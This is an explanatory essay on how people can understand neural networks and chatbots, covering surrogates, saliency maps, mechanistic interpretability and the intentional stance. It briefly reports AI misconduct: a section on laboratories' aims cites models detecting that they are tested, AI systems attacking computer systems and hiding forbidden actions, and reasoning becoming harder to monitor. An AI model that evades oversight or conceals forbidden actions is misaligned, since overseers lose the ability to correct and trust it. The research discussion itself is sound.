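A similar surrogate for a chatbot might use a request's topic and stated purpose to predict whether the chatbot will refuse it. This could give people a useful understanding of the chatbot's refusals, but not of the chatbot as a whole. The surrogate's fidelity would also depend heavily on which requests were used to test it. A decision tree that matched the chatbot on 99% of everyday requests might fail on most requests written to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

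Engineers can imitate a large network across many tasks by *distillation*, in which they train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of the large "teacher". The student runs faster and needs less memory, but it is usually still a neural network. Páez gives the example of a deep network that researchers compressed into a shallow one, which was still a black box. It is therefore hard to make a surrogate for a large model that both covers many tasks and is simple enough for a person to read.

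### From many local explanations to the whole

Instead of fitting one surrogate to the whole model, a person could collect many local explanations and generalise from them. For image classifiers, these are often *saliency maps*. The simplest kind is the gradient,

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

where S is the network's score for one class, such as "cat", and x is the image. The gradient contains a number for every input value, which measures how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. Software then displays these numbers as a picture, for example with brighter pixels where the score is more sensitive.

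If we treat the number of bathrooms as continuous, the gradient of the house formula with the bend is (2,000, 15,000) at 100 square metres and (1,500, 15,000) at 150. Each gradient applies only on its own side of the bend.

Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example about insects from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may take it for a bee. Learning that it has three wings won't change her mind, since it may have lost one, but learning that it has two may lead her to decide it is a fly. Someone who measured only her response to small changes might conclude that the number of wings doesn't matter.

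Rudin adds that a saliency map shows which part of an image matters, but not what the network does with it. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the maps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Räz and Beisbart give two reasons why a sample of saliency maps doesn't provide an understanding of the whole network. First, each map describes a linear approximation close to one image, and maps for images that look very similar may differ considerably, so a person might need an enormous number of maps to cover even part of the possible inputs. Second, generalising from the maps makes sense only if each one is reliable, and other researchers have disputed their reliability.

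The first problem can be large even for a small network. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, and a single layer of 100 units that replace negative sums with zero. Each unit is either at zero or above it, and the network can have a different gradient for each combination of these states. There can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A person who knew the network's weights could calculate all these gradients from the same 100 units, but with only the maps, they could not assume that the next map would resemble the last.

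A random sample of maps can still support conclusions about typical behaviour, though not about rare images or images from another source.

Local explanations are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. Fleisher describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training photographs of wolves. A few such explanations are enough to raise the suspicion, which researchers can then test by adding or removing snow. But even a thousand explanations that highlight only the animals wouldn't prove that the classifier never relies on the background.

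### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed a great deal.

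In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, as Zhang and colleagues had done, so that a new network could only memorise them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain anything about how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

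Some other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in its maps after they had randomised many layers, because the bird was in the image. But a person judging the map by eye could easily have missed that the signs of its numbers, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, no longer matched those in the original map.

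*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. The researchers built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed a modified test on these images, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either method. The researchers also point out that nobody knows what the "correct" maps are. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map describes what it learned accurately.

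As further evidence of this fragility, Páez cites an experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to all the input data. This did not affect the model's performance, but several methods then attributed its outputs to the wrong features. Páez concludes that researchers should at least combine local methods with global ones. Global surrogates have a similar weakness, however. He notes that a small change in the training data can alter an entire decision tree.

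### What a perfectly faithful explanation would describe

Scientists often train a network on data about a disease or the climate, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference would fail even if the network predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful. Scientists check a network's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither check compares how the network works with how the world works.

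They support this with three cases. In the first, a real one, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the outputs changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps displayed the markers in the same way as signs of disease in the lungs, so people needed to know about X-rays and hospitals to tell them apart.

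In the second case, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every group that anyone can test. A network that relies on posture then makes the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and more data of this kind won't help anyone tell the two networks apart. Testing a single sick patient who lies the way healthy patients do would reveal the difference, but somebody has to know enough about the disease to arrange that test.

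The third case has no misleading features. Two networks predict the phenomenon perfectly, but only one works the way the phenomenon does. The estate agency's two programs differ like this, reaching identical prices by different steps. A scientist who happens to have trained the right network will draw a true conclusion from a faithful explanation of it. But she is right by luck, because she would have had equally good evidence for a false conclusion if she had trained the other one.

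Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, which scientists must then support with other theories or experiments. Their argument is therefore compatible with Räz and Beisbart's view that opaque networks can provide some objectual understanding of their subject. It also does not bear on whether people can understand the model itself. People learned nothing new about the infection from the X-ray maps, but they did learn something true and important about the networks.

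A surrogate's fidelity measures how well its outputs match those of the model it imitates, just as reliability measures how well a network's predictions match events. If the auditor's tree agreed with the lender's network on every possible applicant, she would know the network's whole predictor function, but she still wouldn't know whether the network reached its decisions by anything like the tree's questions. To find that out, she would have to examine the network's own calculations.

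## Reverse-engineering a whole neural network

*Mechanistic understanding* of a model is knowledge of the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. The estate agency's two programs quote the same price for every house, so only someone with mechanistic understanding can tell which one the agency is running.

Reading the code is enough to understand such a short program, but researchers have to reconstruct a neural network's steps from its weights. They decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test those descriptions on the network. When one stage fails, they often return to an earlier one, since a part that nobody can describe may be the wrong part to look at.

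### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the colour red or a dog's snout in a photograph. A *circuit* is a group of units and the weights between them that together compute something from features. For example, units in an image classifier that respond to wheels and windows may feed into a unit that responds to cars.

This would be easiest to study if every neuron stood for one feature. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that some neurons do, but that this seemed rare in large language models. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and their leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, a pattern of activity across several neurons. Two neurons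 can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' activity by that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. If only the first feature is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the last two become zero. If the first two features are present, their sums are 0.5 each and the third is −1, so the network still detects the right pair, but at half strength. The scheme works well when features seldom occur together. However, a person watching only the first neuron would see it react to all three features.

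Researchers have trained additional networks, such as *sparse autoencoders*, to translate the activity of a model's neurons into a longer list of features, few of which are active at a time. They then study these features instead of the neurons.

### Adding numbers modulo 113

On a twelve-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours. The transformer they studied most closely has one layer with 512 neurons, and roughly 227,000 parameters in total. It takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers.

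They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all the other pairs right. Researchers call this sudden improvement *grokking*.

By then the network had a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number into an angle. With w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, the angle for a is wa, and the network stores its cosine and sine. It then combines the two inputs as in school trigonometry:

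cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other.

With k = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to tell them apart reliably. The network instead adds the scores for five frequencies. The table shows the result if all five count equally.

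| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer off by 1 | Answer off by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 looks almost the same as the correct one, because 14 × 8 is 112 and a full turn is 113, but frequencies 35 and 52 rule out the wrong answer.

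Nanda and colleagues give several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn numbers into internal values contain only six waves of significant size, and the later parts of the network use five of them. A sum of the predicted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

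Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt the network's performance, while deleting everything else from the scores reduced the error by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and sines made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

By tracking the five frequencies during training, the researchers also found that the network had begun to build the general method after about 1,400 passes, long before its answers to new pairs improved. The sudden improvement came when the network shed what it had memorised.

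### What later work changed

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113. Zhong and colleagues then found a rival method, which they describe in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They call the original method the Clock. In the Pizza method, the network doesn't add the angles but takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. This point lies in the direction of half the summed angle, and the network then doubles that angle. The score for an answer becomes

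|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so it also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 and 9 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ, so a network using this method needs other frequencies to tell them apart.

That work listed the layer's outputs for every possible input to establish that the layer doubles the angle, but left the layer itself a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as numerical integration, in which the neurons act as the thin strips whose areas are added up to estimate the area under a curve.

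McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out a single, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a person identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and the right answer is the one that fits them all.

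Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They studied addition on a clock with 59 hours, grouping the neurons by frequency and analysing each group as a whole. In a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock, the neurons' inputs formed the same disc as in the Pizza networks.

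The finding that the network uses waves has held up, but researchers disagree about how it combines them. Even without settling this, a person who knows about the waves can predict which wrong answers will score highest. However, the original researchers' formulas for the middle step fit well and passed ablation tests, and other researchers with access to the same weights still came to describe that step differently.

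### Testing the methods on a known mechanism

Researchers rarely know beforehand how a network works, so they can't easily tell whether their methods give the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this difficulty by studying a chip whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, and applied standard neuroscience analyses to its transistors.

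One of these analyses involved disabling transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and the other games happened not to need them in the same way, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, though they were only indirectly connected with it. The analyses revealed plenty of structure, but not the arrangement of adders, registers and other components that engineers use to explain the chip.

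Engineers designed the chip in layers, and training doesn't produce such tidy designs. This difference makes the study more worrying for research on networks, if anything, because the methods failed on a system that does have a neat description. Poor access can't explain the failure, since Jonas and Kording could record and change everything.

Standard methods can also find mechanisms where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many small regions that some were bound to look active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases, in which common tools, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.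 Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to first check whether the data can single out one explanation, and to treat any explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

The explanation of the modular addition network holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it predicts particular numbers in the weights that a random network would not have. However, the Clock and the Pizza show why an explanation should also be compared with specific alternatives. The original evidence against chance was strong, but the serious alternative for the middle step was another sensible method.

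### When an account is complete

One way to measure an explanation's completeness is to delete everything it leaves out of the network and see how much of the network's performance remains. When everything but the five waves was deleted, the network's error fell. But performance is an average and, like a surrogate's fidelity, depends on the inputs used to measure it, so an explanation could recover 99% of a language model's performance and still omit the part that matters in an emergency.

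It is harder to predict what the network will do when someone changes the values inside it. Suppose a researcher gives the modular addition network the numbers 3 and 5, but replaces the internal angles for 3 with those for 7. If the explanation is right, the network should answer 12. If many such predictions turn out to be correct, this shows that the parts do what the explanation claims.

This test is less reliable than it looks if researchers can choose where in the network to find the parts. Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if they can use arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They even matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. The complicated translation then performs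 the computation that researchers attribute to the network. So success under intervention is good evidence only if the translation is simple, as it is with the angles.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test of whether someone understands how a network works: they should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

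Their explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the numbers 10, 49, 50 and 30, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 8,000.

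Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof contains a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular network.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95% |
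| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70% |

The middle proof doesn't need to check most inputs separately, because if one of these networks is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The shortest proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter, and at a given length the guarantee was better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. Because of these results, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to reward explanations that are both accurate and simple.

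The guaranteed accuracy fell because the explanation is only approximately true. Each simplification leaves a small remainder that looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. In some proofs this reduced the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero, although the networks hardly ever fail. Similarly, someone who throws a hundred dice can be confident that the total will be near 350 without being able to prove that it won't be 100. A short proof is therefore good evidence that people understand a network, but they may understand it quite well without one.

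The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has loosened the requirement. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy, deduced from its structure rather than generalised from sample runs. The group judges whether an explanation is complete by measuring the remaining surprise in bits. Ten heads in a row carry ten bits of surprise if you believe the coin is fair, but very little once you learn that it has two heads. Any unexplained coincidence within the explanation also counts as surprise. The group claims full understanding when the remaining surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

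By this standard, the group more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters. The group hasn't managed to fully understand the next network it has worked on seriously, which has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second largest of ten numbers. Hilton thinks researchers should be able to fully understand networks with a few hundred parameters easily before they can hope to do the same for language models.

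The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters, and Nanda and colleagues describe it as fully reverse-engineered. They can say this partly because they use a more lenient standard, and partly because the task has a regular structure, which let them describe thousands of weights with one formula. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to reverse-engineer, as work on compressibility would suggest.

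### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse-engineering as its main aim in 2025, partly because of how it wanted to measure progress. Smith and colleagues recommend choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem that stands in for a safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects that it is being tested. Researchers there got further by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity than with more complex methods. Nanda also doubts that full reverse-engineering is achievable. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

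A year later, Anthropic's reasons had more to do with urgency, because a team investigating a recent incident can't wait for a complete account of the model. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

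Some researchers think these changes are a mistake. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once people judge interpretability by its results on tasks, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A reader of the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. That is a fair point about research in general, but it doesn't show that a complete account of a network would turn out to be useful in the same way. The two positions also overlap. Researchers who find the cause of a fault have found part of a mechanism, and DeepMind's team still recommends some curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers limit its time and test the results.

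### Are neurons legible after all?

Cammarata begins his case for optimism with the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network picks out that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model containing the circuit, with ordinary improvements to its design. The share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

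He thinks a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs usually started with one job and expanded into neighbouring ones. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that these shares depend on what one counts as a single job and whether one includes weak activity.

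In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea on a larger model. When they silenced the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step, the model's error rose by just 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given such a description, another AI model could tell a passage that makes the neuron fire from a random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activity well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The 95% result is less impressive than the 73% result, since a text about Colorado, for example, is fairly easy to tell from a random one.

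*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this. It examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The paper also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

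*Part 2* reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. The descriptions are therefore accurate enough to be useful, whether or not the larger thesis is right.

Size is a problem for that thesis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may be as legible as before, but a person following one step of the largest model has about twenty times as many to consider.

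The text used to test descriptions of neurons also matters, because results on ordinary text may not carry over to situations nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up reverse-engineering to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* also questions, on philosophical grounds, the assumption that any large enough catalogue, whether of neurons or of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, would completely describe a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's moves, but this tendency was not written in any line of its code. It came from many rules working together. A language model might have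 similar tendencies that a complete list of its parts would not include.

The list still has some use, since a programmer could probably trace the early queen moves to the rules that cause them. But she would have to know about the tendency before looking for its causes. Cammarata's evidence, if it holds up, would make it much easier to decompose and describe a network. It is less relevant to behaviour that depends on thousands of neurons at once.

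### Understanding spread over many people and machines

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, for a total of 3.3 million poles. A person who read one description per pole, at one a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would need 27 years to finish and would have forgotten most of them by then. *Reverse engineering*, an online overview of this research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. Two hundred people could divide up the descriptions and read them all in seven weeks, but it is unclear whether anyone would then understand the model.

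In *Group understanding*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd compares two answers to this kind of question. On a deflationary account, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, so the 200 readers would not understand the model. On an inflationary account, a group can understand what its members don't. The inflationary account is plausible for an airliner. No single engineer knows every detail of the aircraft, but the engineers can still say what would happen if a part failed, because they know how the parts fit together and whom to ask.

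If the tests philosophers use for individual understanding also apply to groups, a group understands a model if it can infer what the model would do under changed conditions. Two hundred people who had each read about 16,000 descriptions could not do this by pooling their notes, since the effect of a change might depend on neurons in everybody's share. They would need an account of how the neurons in different shares interact, and at least some of them would have to grasp that account individually. Researchers don't yet have such an account for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which has more than twenty authors from over a dozen organisations, is largely a list of unanswered questions.

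Mathematicians have faced a similar difficulty with proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using more than a thousand hours of computer time to check cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof was not *surveyable*, because no mathematician could read through it and check every step, and that accepting it therefore meant relying partly on an experiment. A person can still understand the argument that reduces all possible maps to those cases, and so know why checking them is enough.

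The compact proofs divide in the same way. At one step a second, even the shortest calculation in the table would take a person 24 days, so in practice nobody follows it. People do understand the general argument and the description of attention and copying it is based on. A longer calculation improves the guarantee without helping them understand the network any better.

AI tools make the question more pressing. If agents write millions of accurate descriptions, the result is something like the million-row table of house prices, but in English. A person can look up any neuron and still not see how the whole model behaves. She could instead ask an AI tool what the model would do if someone changed it, and the tool might usually be right. But like Páez's man who has heard from the media why the Earth is warming, she would know the answer without being able to work it out. She may also understand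 the tool no better than she understands the model.

She would be much better off if the tool gave her an explanation short enough to reason with. She could understand the network from an explanation someone else wrote, just as a student can understand the planets from a textbook. She could also test the explanation by working out for herself what it implies, changing the network accordingly, and seeing whether it behaves as she expected. If she gets a few hundred well-chosen predictions right, she has good evidence that the explanation fits the network on inputs of that kind and that she understands it.

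## Predicting a language model from its beliefs, goals and character

People understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. If a friend hates flying and has promised to attend a wedding in Rome, we expect her to look up trains. Many people who use a chatbot every day predict it the same way, from the beliefs, goals and character it seems to have.

### The intentional stance

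Dennett's 1971 essay *Intentional Systems* compares three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. In the *physical stance*, a person calculates its behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is impractical unless something simple has gone wrong, such as the machine being unplugged. In the *design stance*, she uses her knowledge of how the program is meant to work. In the *intentional stance*, she treats the machine as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. For example, a player who has left her rook undefended expects the computer to take it, even if she has never seen its code.

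The house formula is short enough to use directly, so the intentional stance adds nothing to it. The stance is more useful for a language model, whose calculations are too long to follow and whose steps nobody designed. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her son is allergic to nuts and asks for a cake recipe. She expects one without ground almonds because she assumes the chatbot has registered the allergy, knows almonds are nuts and aims to help.

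Whether the chatbot really believes anything depends on what a belief is. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts realists, who think that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can often guess correctly, with interpretationists, who think it is more like having style or talent. He combines parts of both views: beliefs need not be separate items inside the head, but the patterns they describe are real. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman learns on the phone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle, whichever of many routes the husband takes home. A Martian could calculate this too, but in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the human's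 success would look miraculous to anyone without the ideas of belief and desire.

For Dennett, a language model has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and widely enough. It doesn't have to be conscious or contain any particular mechanism.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants to use evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that it is hot outside. A *propositional attitude* is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 25% likely. Propositional interpretability means explaining a system in terms of these attitudes.

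Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough. If researchers find "kill" and "humans", they still don't know whether the network represents killing humans or not killing them. They also need to know the network's attitude toward what it represents, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Research on circuits describes the algorithms a network runs, but it may not show what the network represents or what attitude it takes.

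Chalmers's proposal adapts a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and using those facts to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers starts instead from a network's weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. The result would be a *thought log*, a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

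To write such a log, researchers have to decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers discusses two principles for deciding this. The first is based on what information the state carries, so a state that reliably occurs when the input contains cats may represent cats. The second is based on how the network uses the state, for example whether strengthening it makes the model talk about cats.

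Existing methods produce only fragments of a log. Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But its completion of "Rome has a tower called" did not name the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person with that belief probably would have named it. Kenneth Li and colleagues read the positions of the pieces in the board game Othello from a network's activity. When they changed the activity that represented a piece, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. They needed to know the true position of every piece to do this, and such facts are easy to get in a game but much harder to get for most of what a language model writes about. Their method also finds something like beliefs, but not goals.

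Chalmers himself notes that a system may have infinitely many attitudes, since anyone who believes that it is raining can also be said to believe that it is raining or that pigs fly. He therefore suggests logging only the active or most important ones. But a list of active judgements describes only one run of the model. To understand the model as a whole, a person would also need to know its dispositional attitudes, which are stored in the weights and become active only in some situations.

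A model may also answer the same question differently depending on the wording. Chalmers compares this to "in-between believing", Eric Schwitzgebel's term for when a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't. What a belief is about may also depend on the world outside the believer. On a planet where the liquid in the lakes only looked like water, thoughts about "water" would be about that other liquid. Researchers would then have to include the model's surroundings in their account of its beliefs, or settle for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Finally, AI systems may not follow the psychological rules that hold for people. Chalmers expects them to follow at least one, that a system acts in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

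Predicting a model from its beliefs and goals doesn't require it to have a mind. Chalmers allows for *generalised* attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. He treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires as a separate question. Generalised attitudes require less of a system than human beliefs do, but Chalmers expects to find them in its internal workings, whereas Dennett requires only a pattern in its behaviour.

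### What people expect after seeing one answer

Both views are more useful if people attribute the right things to a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise about what a model can do. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

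Most randomly paired questions didn't change people's estimates. When people did revise them, they followed consistent patterns, which the researchers could partly predict by training BERT on the responses. They then used BERT's predictions in place of people's estimates to see how well these matched the actual answers of eight models. Each estimate received the score

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

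where b is the estimated chance of a correct answer, y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

| Model | User who wants to be 50% sure | User who wants to be 99% sure |
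|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the less cautious user and the worst for the more cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident. But the differences in the last column are tiny. Because wrong answers carry so much weight there, the scores mean that people would have given wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model they came from. The differences in the middle column may not reflect much insight either, because capable models are right more often. Someone who gave every answer a 62% chance would score 0.57 on a model that was right 79% of the time and 0.47 on one that was right 36% of the time.

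Wrong expectations can make a better model less useful. One model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who knows the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and always gets correct answers. If she assumes the second model can do all three, and asks it equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

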